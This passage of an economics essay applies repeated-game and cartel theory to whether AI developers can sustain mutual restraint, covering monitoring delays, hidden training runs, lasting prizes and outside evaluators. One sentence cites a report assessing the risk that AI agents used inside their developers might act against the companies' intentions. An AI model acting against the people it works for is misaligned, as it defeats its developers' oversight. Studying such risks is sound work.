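If the interest rate is zero, the firms in the 10/18/4 example need at least a 57% chance of another round to hold back. At that chance, a rivalry lasts 2.3 rounds on average. The firms could therefore hold back in a rivalry they expect to last two or three rounds, but not in one they know will last exactly a hundred.

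How long this is in calendar time depends on how quickly firms respond to each other. Suppose two developers expect their rivalry to last another three years on average, with a constant chance of ending, and face an interest rate of 10% a year. If each can respond to a deviation within a quarter, their discount factor per round is about 0.90, far above the threshold. If a response takes a year, it is 0.61, which is barely enough. With an expected two years left and a one-year response, it is 0.45, and restraint fails. So short timelines do not rule out restraint if developers notice and react to deviations quickly.

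### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people respond to the chance that a game will continue or just to its length. In the experiment, 390 UCLA undergraduates played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the pair continued, with a chance of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, pairs played exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the expected lengths under the die. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated, excluding the first three games of each treatment, when they were still learning.

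| | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 9% | 10% |
| Two rounds expected or fixed: first round | 31% | 13% |
| Two rounds expected or fixed: second round | 26% | 7% |
| Four rounds expected or fixed: first round | 46% | 35% |
| Four rounds expected or fixed: fourth round | 35% | 11% |

When participants knew which round was the last, they cooperated in that round about as rarely as in a one-round game. They also cooperated less from the start than when they did not know when the game would end. Backward induction implies this lower cooperation, but participants still cooperated far more than it predicts.

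Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, with critical discount factors of 0.54 and 0.45. With a 50% chance of continuing, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only under the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation was clearly more common above the threshold, but most pairs still failed to cooperate.

As people gain experience with a repeated game, the chance of another round affects their choices more. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would increase first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in people's first game, 39 in their seventh and 61 in their fifteenth. Cooperation was high only where it was a good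 choice even for someone quite unsure what the other player would do.

A similar measure works for games with a known end. Suppose that in the 10/18/4 example, where the victim gets 1, a firm can either compete from the start or hold back until its rival competes. Over four rounds, holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a 23% chance of doing the same. Over eight rounds, 8% is enough, because the possible gain from holding back grows with each round while the firm can be exploited only once.

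Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used this measure to test whether people cooperate more in longer games because cooperation requires less confidence in the other player or because they struggle to reason backwards through many rounds. They compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs were less favourable, so that cooperation required about the same confidence in both. If difficulty reasoning backwards were the cause, the longer game should have produced more cooperation, but first-round cooperation was similar in both games, mostly between 40% and 60%.

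Embrey and colleagues had each participant play 20 or 30 games, enough for unravelling to show. In the eight-round game with the more favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last rounds fell. People learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and they began defecting about one round earlier for every ten games they played. Embrey and colleagues also simulated much longer play with a learning model fitted to each participant. In that eight-round game, some early-round cooperation survived even after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

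Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. People also seem to foresee much of this behaviour. In the experiment in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, participants' beliefs about their partners were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known end.

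AI developers would approach a decisive milestone only once, whereas participants in these experiments repeated the game thirty times with new partners. The participants' slow learning suggests that a known end would not immediately destroy the developers' restraint. But a company with strategists and a great deal at stake may think several rounds ahead without practice.

### Booms and downturns

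Firms weigh the gain from undercutting rivals today against future losses from retaliation, so a long horizon does not help much when today's gain is exceptionally large. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines firms whose demand fluctuates, using a model detailed in an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). Firms see current demand before they set prices but cannot use it to predict later demand, so a boom raises the gain from undercutting but not the future losses from retaliation.

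The firms reduce restraint just enough that none of them gains from deviating. They charge the monopoly price up to some level of demand, and above that level they lower the price as demand rises. If they could choose only between the monopoly price and full competition, restraint would end abruptly at high demand. Developers deciding whether to release a model at all may face something closer to this all-or-nothing choice.

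In Haltiwanger and Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991), firms also anticipate where demand is going. The gain from deviating is still greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest in a recession, because a price war then costs firms little in lost profit.

Both effects appear in the 10/18/4 example. If a boom doubles every profit for this round only, a deviator gains 16 now and loses 6 in each later round, so the critical discount factor rises from 0.57 to 8/11, about 0.73. If today is normal but all later profits will be half as large, a deviator gains 8 now and loses 3 in each later round, and the critical factor is again 8/11.

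The two models give different predictions for a boom that firms expect to continue. Under Rotemberg and Saloner's assumptions, high demand weakens restraint regardless of what came before it. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, the price at any given level of demand is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) links the difference to whether fast growth in one period tends to continue into the next. Collusive prices may rise in booms if it does, and may fall if growth tends to reverse.

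Restraint is slightly harder to sustain when demand moves in regular cycles than when it swings randomly. In the price-setting case of Ivaldi and colleagues, the threshold for swings of 50% rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 if high and low demand alternate predictably, because retaliation against a deviation at the peak begins when demand is low.

Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. They also found that cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle, although an earlier account had singled out cement as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions. This is evidence against the old belief that price wars happen in recessions. It is weaker evidence against Haltiwanger and Harrington, because prices in their model also move against the cycle at some discount factors. A better test would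 compare two periods with equal demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling.

Current revenue cannot show whether AI developers' restraint is secure. A developer that expects years of growth has a lot to lose if restraint breaks down, while one that expects the boom to end soon has a reason to abandon restraint now.

### A prize that retaliation cannot take back

So far, a deviating firm has gained for one round and then faced retaliation. Suppose that deviating also raises the firm's chance of winning a prize, such as a lasting lead in AI. Let W be the present value of the prize and d the increase in the probability of winning it, and assume that retaliation cannot undo this increase.

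At a discount factor of 0.8, retaliation costs the deviator 6 in every later round, worth 6 × 0.8/0.2 = 24 today. The deviator gains 8 at once and dW in expectation, so restraint holds if

8 + dW ≤ 24.

When the prize W is 100, twice what a firm would earn by holding back forever, deviating is worth the retaliation if it raises the firm's chance of winning by more than 16 percentage points (d > 0.16).

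| Discount factor | Cost of retaliation | Largest tolerable d if W = 100 | Largest tolerable d if W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.8 | 24 | 16 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.9 | 54 | 46 points | 4.6 points |

Patience does less to sustain restraint when there is a prize for being ahead at the end. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 are far above the threshold of 0.57 that applies without a prize, but a prize of 1,000 would tempt them to deviate for a gain of five points.

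Restraint is easier to sustain when the prize is further away, because a distant prize is worth less today. At a discount factor of 0.8, a prize that will be worth 100 in five rounds is worth 33 now, and the limit on d is 49 points. One round before the prize, the limit is 20 points. Restraint that has held for years may therefore fail shortly before the milestone, even if the firms' patience and trust have not changed.

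The limit also rises if a rival can cancel part of the deviator's advantage. If the rival cancels half of it, a deviator at 0.8 needs an initial advantage of more than 32 points when the prize is 100. If the rival reacts at once, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the deviator has no time to build a lead.

A shared danger also raises the limit. Suppose each firm starts with an even chance of winning the prize, and deviating adds a 10% risk of a disaster that destroys all profits and the prize. Deviating is then profitable only if it improves the firm's chances by more than 27 percentage points, compared with 16 without that risk.

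In extreme cases, a prize can remove the common interest that restraint depends on. Roth and Murnighan ran two early experiments with random endings in which participants' pay did not rise in proportion to their points. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that one of them gave a prize to the best player. Dal Bó notes that this in effect made the game constant-sum, meaning that one participant could gain only at another's expense. Cooperation in the first round was only 36% even with a 90% chance that the game would continue, but participants also faced programmed opponents and had little practice, so the prize may not explain the result.

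### Whether AI competition has an end

People who call AI competition a race with an end usually mean that the first developer to reach some level of capability will keep its lead for good, as happens in Tan's model. Others expect markets and rivalry to continue after any milestone, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Restraint can fail even if the firms remain rivals after the prize is won. The calculation above already allows for this possibility, and restraint still fails once dW exceeds 16. For the counter-claim to hold, the advantage of arriving first must also be small or temporary. If rivals catch up within a few rounds, W may be little more than some extra months of sales. But W may be very large, even with rivals still in business, if the leader can use its system to build the next one faster than anyone else.

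An end to the competition also does not destroy restraint by itself. If its date is uncertain and nobody gains from being ahead when it comes, it only lowers the discount factor. A forecast that AI will reach human level within three years is therefore incomplete evidence about a developer's incentives, because it does not include how much the first developer would win or how much a few months of faster work would improve a developer's chances of being first.

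Developers act on their beliefs about these quantities, and one firm that believes the prize is large can be enough to end restraint. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and deviating would raise either firm's chance of winning by five percentage points. A firm that values the prize at 10 expects to gain 8.5 from deviating and lose 24, so it holds back. A firm that values the prize at 1,000 expects to gain 58 and lose the same 24, so it races.

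Restraint before the milestone also depends on what happens after it. If the firms remain fairly equal rivals, they could race for the prize and then return to restraint, much as firms in a boom can cut prices without starting a price war. With a dangerous technology, however, that lapse in restraint might come just when the systems were becoming most powerful. If the winner leaves the others behind for good, the firms can't return to mutual restraint. When everyone expects that breakdown on a known date, restraint can fail earlier too, as cooperation can in a repeated game with a known last round.

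A leader is easier to hold to restraint if it still needs its rivals. It may want their agreement on technical standards, access to their patents or their cooperation against misuse. In Benoît and Krishna's terms, the rivals could then threaten to withhold cooperation in the end-game, provided that withholding it was itself an equilibrium. To deter a deviation just before the milestone, the threatened loss would have to exceed 8 + dW, which is 38 for a prize (W) of 100 and a gain (d) of 30 points. A developer that expected its lead to make it independent of everyone else would not fear this loss.

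## Weak and delayed monitoring

Rivals can only retaliate against a deviation they know about. The calculations so far assume that each firm learns what its rival did within one round, or even instantly. But a cement maker can give a large builder a private discount, and an AI developer can train a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. Secrecy gives a deviator more time to profit before retaliation starts. It also makes it harder for the other firms to tell whether a bad month was due to chance or to a rival's deviation.

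### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that a cartel's survival depends on how well its members can detect secret price cuts. Sellers who agree on a high price can each earn more by secretly cutting it, but the gain disappears once rivals discover the cut and match it. A cartel that detects cuts slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or limit itself to customers it can monitor.

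Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount. A seller that offers the discount to 100 customers then has a 63% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that offers it to 1,000 customers is almost certain to be. A discount to a single large customer has a 99% chance of staying secret. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against small buyers than against large ones. He also expected it to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, and badly in construction, where the buyers keep changing.

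A secret discount is only worth giving if it attracts customers, so the main evidence of cheating is a loss of customers. Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take before its rival became suspicious. With two sellers and 20 buyers, each with a 95% chance of returning to its usual supplier, the cheating firm could raise its sales by 6.9%. With 100 buyers, the figure falls to 3.1% because random losses average out. With 20 buyers who return only 80% of the time, the figure rises to 12.6%.

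A commentary, *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compares monitoring to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds. A player who loses 20 may just be unlucky, since that happens about 8% of the time with a fair die. At the same odds, the chance of losing 40 of 100 rounds is about 2%, and the chance of losing 400 of 1,000 is practically nil. Firms with noisy evidence likewise have to wait before they can be confident.

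### What a delay costs

Suppose that in the 10/18/4 example, rivals react to a deviation only after k periods. The deviator earns 18 in each of those periods and 4 in every later one. Restraint holds if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 4δᵏ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 8/14, so the critical discount factor is 0.57 to the power 1/k.

| Periods before rivals react | Critical discount factor |
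|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.93 |

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same pattern for two price-setting firms. If the firms fix their prices for T periods at a time, the threshold is 0.50 to the power 1/T. A firm that knows about a deviation but cannot respond yet is no better off than one that has not noticed it.

Two developers with quarterly rounds and a discount factor of 0.90 could sustain restraint with a monitoring delay of up to five quarters. With a discount factor of 0.80, they could do so only with a delay of up to two quarters.

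Delay does more damage when there is a lasting prize for being ahead. With a discount factor of 0.80 and a prize of 100, the firms in the example could resist the temptation to deviate if doing so raised their chance of winning by up to 16 percentage points. If the deviation stays hidden for one more period, the deviator gains 14.4 instead of 8 and loses 19.2 instead of 24 to retaliation. The largest increase the firms could resist then falls to about 5 points, while the extra time probably gives the deviator a larger lead.

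### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that never learn for certain whether a rival cheated. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. A low price could mean that a rival produced too much or that demand fell.

The firms agree on a trigger price and hold back output while the market price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, they start a price war, in which they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods before returning to restraint. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and the firms set the trigger so that the extra risk outweighs the gain.

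In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still occur whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can work out that weak demand caused the low price. They start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, every firm could overproduce without risking one, and would.

Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version with two price-setting firms. In each period demand disappears with probability μ, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. After such a period, both firms sell at cost for T periods. Deviating doubles a firm's profit if demand is normal but always triggers a war. From their formulas, restraint holds if

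2(1 − μ)δ − (1 − 2μ)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

The table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and gives the shortest price war that deters cheating. The last column compares the firms' profit with what they would earn if they could always tell bad luck from cheating.

| Chance of no demand in a period | Shortest price war that works | Share of profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 85% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 75% |
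| 30% | 4 periods | 52% |
| 40% | 8 periods | 33% |

Above about 44%, even permanent retaliation is not enough. Worse information therefore makes restraint less valuable before it makes restraint impossible.

So a price war can be a sign that collusion is working. Green and Porter criticized the view that authorities can leave an industry alone because repeated price wars show that its cartels keep failing. But they thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to settle on something as complicated as a trigger price and the length of a price war. Rivals who have never talked may therefore find it hard to end a war together.

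When firms retaliate with a temporary price war, customers benefit. AI developers would retaliate with a temporary race, which could endanger the public even if nobody had cheated. The more capable systems built during the race would also remain after it ended.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It operated before the United States had a federal antitrust law, so its members could agree on rates openly. They could count the grain cars leaving one another's yards, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains, but could not see whether a rival had secretly offered a shipper a lower rate.

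The surviving data cover 328 weeks, from the start of 1880 to April 1886. According to a course exercise on MIT OpenCourseWare, they include total grain shipments, the cartel's posted price, whether the firms were reported to be colluding, and whether the Great Lakes were open to shipping. Ships competed with the railways when the lakes were not frozen.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used these data to test whether the railways had switched between collusion and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in price and quantity. Porter rejected the second explanation. Green and Porter reported estimates close to a 2.5% chance of a price war starting each week, with each war lasting ten weeks. At those rates, the railways would have had about one war a year and spent a fifth of their time in price wars.

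Switching alone does not show what started the wars. Ellison (1994) studied the same cartel to compare Green and Porter's explanation with Rotemberg and Saloner's, in which high demand tempts firms to undercut one another. The estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's explanation. Ellison also looked for signs of secret discounts by the railways, which firms should not offer in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

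In *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009) added information that Porter had left out, including outside transport rates and shocks in the grain market. They found that unexpected shocks, not the demand cycle, triggered the cartel's instability. This also favours an explanation based on poor information, since firms would not be suspicious of a fall in business they all expected.

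The railways differed from Green and Porter's model, in which firms see the price but not one another's output. They saw output but not the prices that rivals really charged, which is closer to the situation Stigler described. Their cartel is good evidence that restraint can survive repeated breakdowns, but weaker evidence for the model's particular trigger. It also had a formal organization to restart cooperation, which tacit coordination lacks.

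### When acting more often makes things worse

Shorter periods help restraint if firms see deviations clearly, because retaliation comes sooner, but they can weaken it if information is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that cooperation may become harder when partners act more often, and that they can sometimes do better by receiving their information late and in batches.

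Suppose firms watch a noisy market price, and a full year of cheating lowers its yearly average by one standard deviation. The firms retaliate after any reading so low that it would occur only 5% of the time if no one cheated. They can act and check the price once a year, once a quarter or once a week. The table treats the 10/18/4 profits as yearly amounts and ignores discounting.

| Firms act and check | Chance of alarm if a rival cheats | False alarms per year | Yearly cost of false alarms |
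|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 26% | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Quarterly | 13% | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Weekly | 6.6% | 2.6 | 25 |

A week of cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6.6%. It earns the cheating firm only 8/52, or about 0.15, so retaliation that costs the firm 9.6 is enough to deter it. But the firms would have to retaliate after 2.6 false alarms a year, at a yearly cost of about 25. Restraint earns only 6 a year more than competition, so with weekly checks the firms would lose more from retaliation than they gain from restraint. A stricter alarm would produce fewer false alarms, but each one would require harsher retaliation.

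*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two firms that choose their output and see a price that moves continuously with random noise. It proves that as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn from collusion falls to what they would earn by competing.

Whether firms can act quickly and still cooperate depends on the kind of information they rely on. Abreu and colleagues distinguish bad news, which arrives more often when someone cheats, from good news, which arrives more often when everyone cooperates. Cooperation can survive rapid action if firms rely on sufficiently informative bad news. If they rely on good news, rapid action destroys cooperation, because a short period without good news is normal even when nobody cheats.

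For AI developers, a leak about a secret training run would be bad news about a rival's restraint, and a published safety result would be good news. A week without a safety paper is almost no evidence of whether a rival is still holding back, but a credible leak could be strong evidence that it isn't, provided that leaks are much rarer among developers who are holding back.

### When each firm sees something different

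The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has started and when it will end. Firms that each have their own private evidence may not share this knowledge. For example, a developer might retaliate because of a rumour it heard from a rival's former employee. The rival, which hasn't heard the rumour, would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate in turn.

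The developer also has a reason to ignore the rumour. If it believes its rival is following a plan to hold back, it should conclude that the rumour is probably false. Retaliating would then start a costly race needlessly. But if firms always ignore their private evidence, they cannot use it to deter cheating.

Restraint can still survive if the firms' private signals are accurate and closely related, or if the firms can tell one another what they have seen. But a firm might invent a suspicion to excuse a race it already wanted. A public report avoids much of this problem because all the firms can see it and know that the others have seen it too.

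### What AI developers can see of one another

Developers can see a rival's releases and prices as soon as they are public, and anyone can test a released model. Developers can also see some of the rival's spending on chips, data centres and electricity. But the rival might be using a data centre to train a new model, serve customers or run safety tests, so its spending is better evidence of what it could do than of what it is doing.

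Internal models and training runs are much harder to observe than releases. A developer can use a model internally long before announcing it, and may also work through an affiliate. Two developers could therefore keep to an understanding about release dates while secretly racing to build better models, and they would appear restrained to anyone watching only releases.

Leaks may partly make up for weak monitoring. If 1,000 people know about a training run and each has a 0.1% chance per month of revealing it to a rival, the rival has a 63% chance of hearing about it within a month. If only 100 people know, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that people leak independently, which is unlikely if a company enforces secrecy well. Rumours can also be false. Stigler noted that buyers often invented lower offers to test sellers, and an AI investor or supplier might likewise exaggerate what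 a rival has built.

### How long a model can stay hidden

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add hidden progress to their model of two firms that can race or pace. A new internal model stays hidden for a fixed time L, until the firm deploys it and its rival sees it. If one firm starts racing, its rival keeps pacing for L and then races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress, and the rival can never close it.

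Proposition 4 in the paper describes when pacing can survive. As before, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing survives up to some maximum lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing survives any lag.

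Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7 whenever deployed capability is above the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of initial profit. While its rival is still pacing, the value of a racing firm's profits falls at a combined rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.2, which accounts for discounting, growth and danger. Once the rival races as well, the rate is 2.7. Racing in secret is therefore worth

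B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.7L)/2.7.

The factor e^(0.5L) is the lasting benefit of the lead. Combining the exponents gives

B(L) = 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L).

If the rival detects racing immediately, racing is worth 0.370, less than the 0.400 from pacing. If the rival never found out, racing would be worth 0.4545. Setting B(L), the value of racing with a detection lag of L, equal to 0.400 gives e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L = 0.434/2.2 ≈ 0.20. With a longer lag, either firm would gain by racing in secret.

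At a hazard of 0.9, the two rates become 2.4 and 2.9, and

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

This equals 0.400 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L = 1.461/2.4 ≈ 0.61. The same calculation gives the limits for other hazards.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | No limit |

Faster progress shortens the time for which developers can safely remain ignorant of one another's work. If one unit of time is ten years, then the discount rate is 30% a year, a hazard of 0.7 is 7% a year, and the firms could tolerate a lag of about two years. If profits, danger, discounting and development all moved five times as fast, the firms could tolerate a lag of less than five months.

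In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. In practice, developers use internal systems for their own research. If that speeds up work on the next system, secret racing creates a larger lead than in the example. If internal use is dangerous, the racing firm also exposes itself to the danger sooner, which makes secret racing less attractive.

### Detecting that a rival has stopped

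Developers also need to know when a rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay.

If both firms know that the other is rational, racing for ever can be an equilibrium whenever news arrives at a rate below

rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate and λ the hazard. In the main example (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1), the threshold is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 time units. This is surprisingly long, since the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster. But stopping together is worth 10 and racing for ever only 1.18, so a small chance of stopping the race is enough. If the hazard were 0.55, the longest average delay would be six units.

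When news arrives faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. They may still hesitate, because each would like to stop second and gain a lead. Faster news makes that lead less valuable, while waiting still harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, in a wider class of cases, the expected distance the firms go beyond their full-information limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay once news is fast enough.

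Faster news about a rival's actions can do harm when a firm suspects that the rival may never stop. It makes stopping first easier because the rival responds sooner, but it makes stopping together harder because a firm loses little by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. The table applies the paper's formulas to the main example, where trust is the chance that the rival is willing to stop.

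| Average time for news to arrive | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
| Instant | No level is enough | 5% |

If trust is below both figures in the same row, the firms race until disaster. Two firms that each see an 8.3% chance that the other is willing to stop can stop together when the average delay is 4. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 2, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and disaster becomes certain. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about half a unit.

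The trap is narrow in this example. Firms with more than about 12% trust avoid it, and below about 5% no improvement in monitoring helps. The result suggests that developers who deeply distrust each other may gain little from a small improvement in monitoring. Because it concerns permanent stops, it does not show that faster detection of secret racing would hurt firms that are pacing.

### Outside evaluators and published data

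Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator that works inside the company. They give METR, an organization that tests AI models, as an example. At a hazard of 0.7 in their pacing model, an evaluator that cut the lag from 0.3 to 0.1 would make pacing possible again.

In May 2026 METR published *Frontier risk report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies that developed them might act against those companies' intentions. The report appeared seven weeks after the period it covered, a short delay compared with many of the limits above. But it assessed danger, and restraint on speed would also require regular information about how fast each developer was progressing.

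An evaluator shortens the delay in monitoring only if its findings reach the other developers. If it must keep a developer's progress confidential, it might make that developer safer without giving rivals any reason to hold back. It could instead publish a simple finding, such as whether training had passed an agreed limit, and keep the technical details secret.

An evaluator also needs a way to check what a company tells it. Stigler reported that some colluding sellers inspected one another's accounts, but he thought this gave only limited assurance and that the best evidence came from buyers. An AI evaluator could similarly compare a developer's records with information from chip suppliers and data-centre operators. Without such checks, a developer could show the evaluator one training run and hide another.

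Published progress data are a weaker remedy because the developer chooses what to measure and when to publish, and rivals cannot repeat a test that relies on the developer's private data. If the figures come out once a year, a developer that starts racing just after publication has almost twelve months before the next figures can reveal it.

Ivaldi and colleagues point out that deviations are easier to detect in data on individual firms than in industry totals, and that even detailed data may not help if they arrive late. Timely figures for each developer would therefore strengthen restraint the most, whatever its purpose. Firms could use them to delay a useful product as well as to slow down a dangerous one.

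Monitoring from inside a company also depends on what its staff are allowed to tell outsiders. Suppose a developer dismisses an employee who had been in contact with an evaluator. The developer says the employee broke its confidentiality rules, and the employee says informing the evaluator was part of the job.

If the company is right, an evaluator could still work within its rules, provided that staff know exactly what they may share. Employees who are unsure may keep quiet to be safe. If the employee is right, colleagues have learned that they could lose their jobs for informing the evaluator, and they will probably say less. When staff withhold information for either reason, rivals would find it harder to interpret an evaluator's silence, which could mean that the developer was showing restraint or that nobody had felt free to report that it wasn't.

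## Retaliation that rivals do not believe in

A developer that learns a rival has deviated must still decide whether to retaliate, which usually costs money. A rival tempted to deviate will therefore consider whether the others would really pay that cost. If retaliating would not be in their interest once the deviation has happened, the threat is not credible and deters nobody, however much damage retaliation would do.

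Suppose a firm in the 10/18/4 example threatens to give its product away for a year if its rival deviates. Once the rival has deviated, it has earned its 18, and free products won't undo that gain. The firm would then do better to compete normally and earn 4. A rival that can work this out ignores the threat. The threat of ordinary competition is credible but may be too mild to deter the rival.

### Short, harsh punishments

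At a discount factor of 0.50, a firm that deviates in the example expects to earn 22, even if competition then lasts forever, while a firm that holds back expects to earn 20. Suppose the firms could also fight a price war in which both sell below cost and each loses 8 per round. A firm that stayed out of the war would earn nothing, which is better than losing 8, so neither would fight without some further reason.

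Abreu (1986) found such a reason in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, which studies firms that choose how much to produce. After a deviation, the firms go through one very costly round and then return to restraint. If either fails to do its part, they start the punishment again. In the example, this plan works at a discount factor of 0.50.

| Situation | Value of following the plan | Value of departing from it once |
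|---|---|---|
| Restraint has held so far | 20 | 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 19 |
| A round of price war is due | −8 + 0.5 × 20 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Each firm fights because fighting is the only way back to restraint. The critical discount factor falls from 0.57 to 0.44.

If the firms returned to restraint after one round whether or not they had fought, sitting out would be worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and fighting only 2. Nobody would fight, so a deviator would have nothing to fear. Firms therefore need a reward for fighting or a threat of punishment for sitting out. The punishment also can't be too harsh. If the war cost each firm 12, fighting would be worth −2 and sitting out −1, so the firms would not fight even to restore restraint.

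*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that a plan needs only one punishment for each player, the worst that is credible. The same punishment can follow any departure from the plan, whether the player cheated a little, cheated a lot or failed to punish someone else. This suits firms that observe one another perfectly, but developers with unreliable evidence would risk imposing their harshest punishment on a rival that had kept to the plan.

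### Firms that cannot hit back

Retaliation also requires spare capacity. Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 10 for it, and production costs nothing. Two sellers share the market and earn 500 each. The larger seller could serve all 100 buyers. If the smaller seller could too, a price war would leave the larger seller with no profit, and its critical discount factor would be 0.50. If the smaller seller could serve only 60, the larger seller could still charge the other 40 the full price and earn 400. Its critical discount factor would then be (1,000 − 500)/(1,000 − 400), or about 0.83.

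In *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Brock and Scheinkman (1985) found that an additional firm can make restraint easier because it adds capacity for retaliation. If every seller in the example can serve 60 buyers, the critical discount factor is 0.50 with two sellers, 0.44 with three and 0.58 with four. With three sellers, any two can serve the whole market, so a price war leaves a deviator with nothing. A fourth seller can't make the punishment worse, but it reduces each seller's share of the profit from restraint.

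An AI developer needs spare chips, staff and money to respond when a rival speeds up. If it is already working at full speed, its threat to speed up is not credible. But the spare chips that would let it retaliate would also let it break the mutual restraint, so rivals may not find them reassuring. Chip suppliers and cloud companies can cut off computing power, so they may be able to impose sanctions that no developer can.

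### Firms with little left to lose

Suppose a small firm earns 5 under restraint instead of 10, but could earn 18 by deviating and would earn 4 under competition. Retaliation costs it only 1 per round, and its critical discount factor is 13/14, about 0.93. Its rivals could deter it more easily by giving it a larger share. If it earned 8 under restraint, its critical discount factor would fall to 0.71.

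A firm that expects to close within a year is harder to deter, because it will not be around for most of the retaliation. An AI start-up that needs a spectacular release to attract its next investors may be in this position. Rivals could threaten to take its customers, but it would lose them anyway without the release.

### When the firms would rather forgive

After a deviation, permanent competition gives each firm 4 per round, when restraint would give each 10. The deviator can propose that they return to restraint, and its rival gains by accepting. If the deviator expected this from the beginning, the threat of permanent competition would not have stopped it.

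The usual test of credibility is whether one firm would gain by changing its own plan alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, asked which plans players would keep if they could also change them together. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation where all of them would prefer another situation in the same plan. Permanent competition and the short price war both fail this test, because both firms would rather return to restraint at once.

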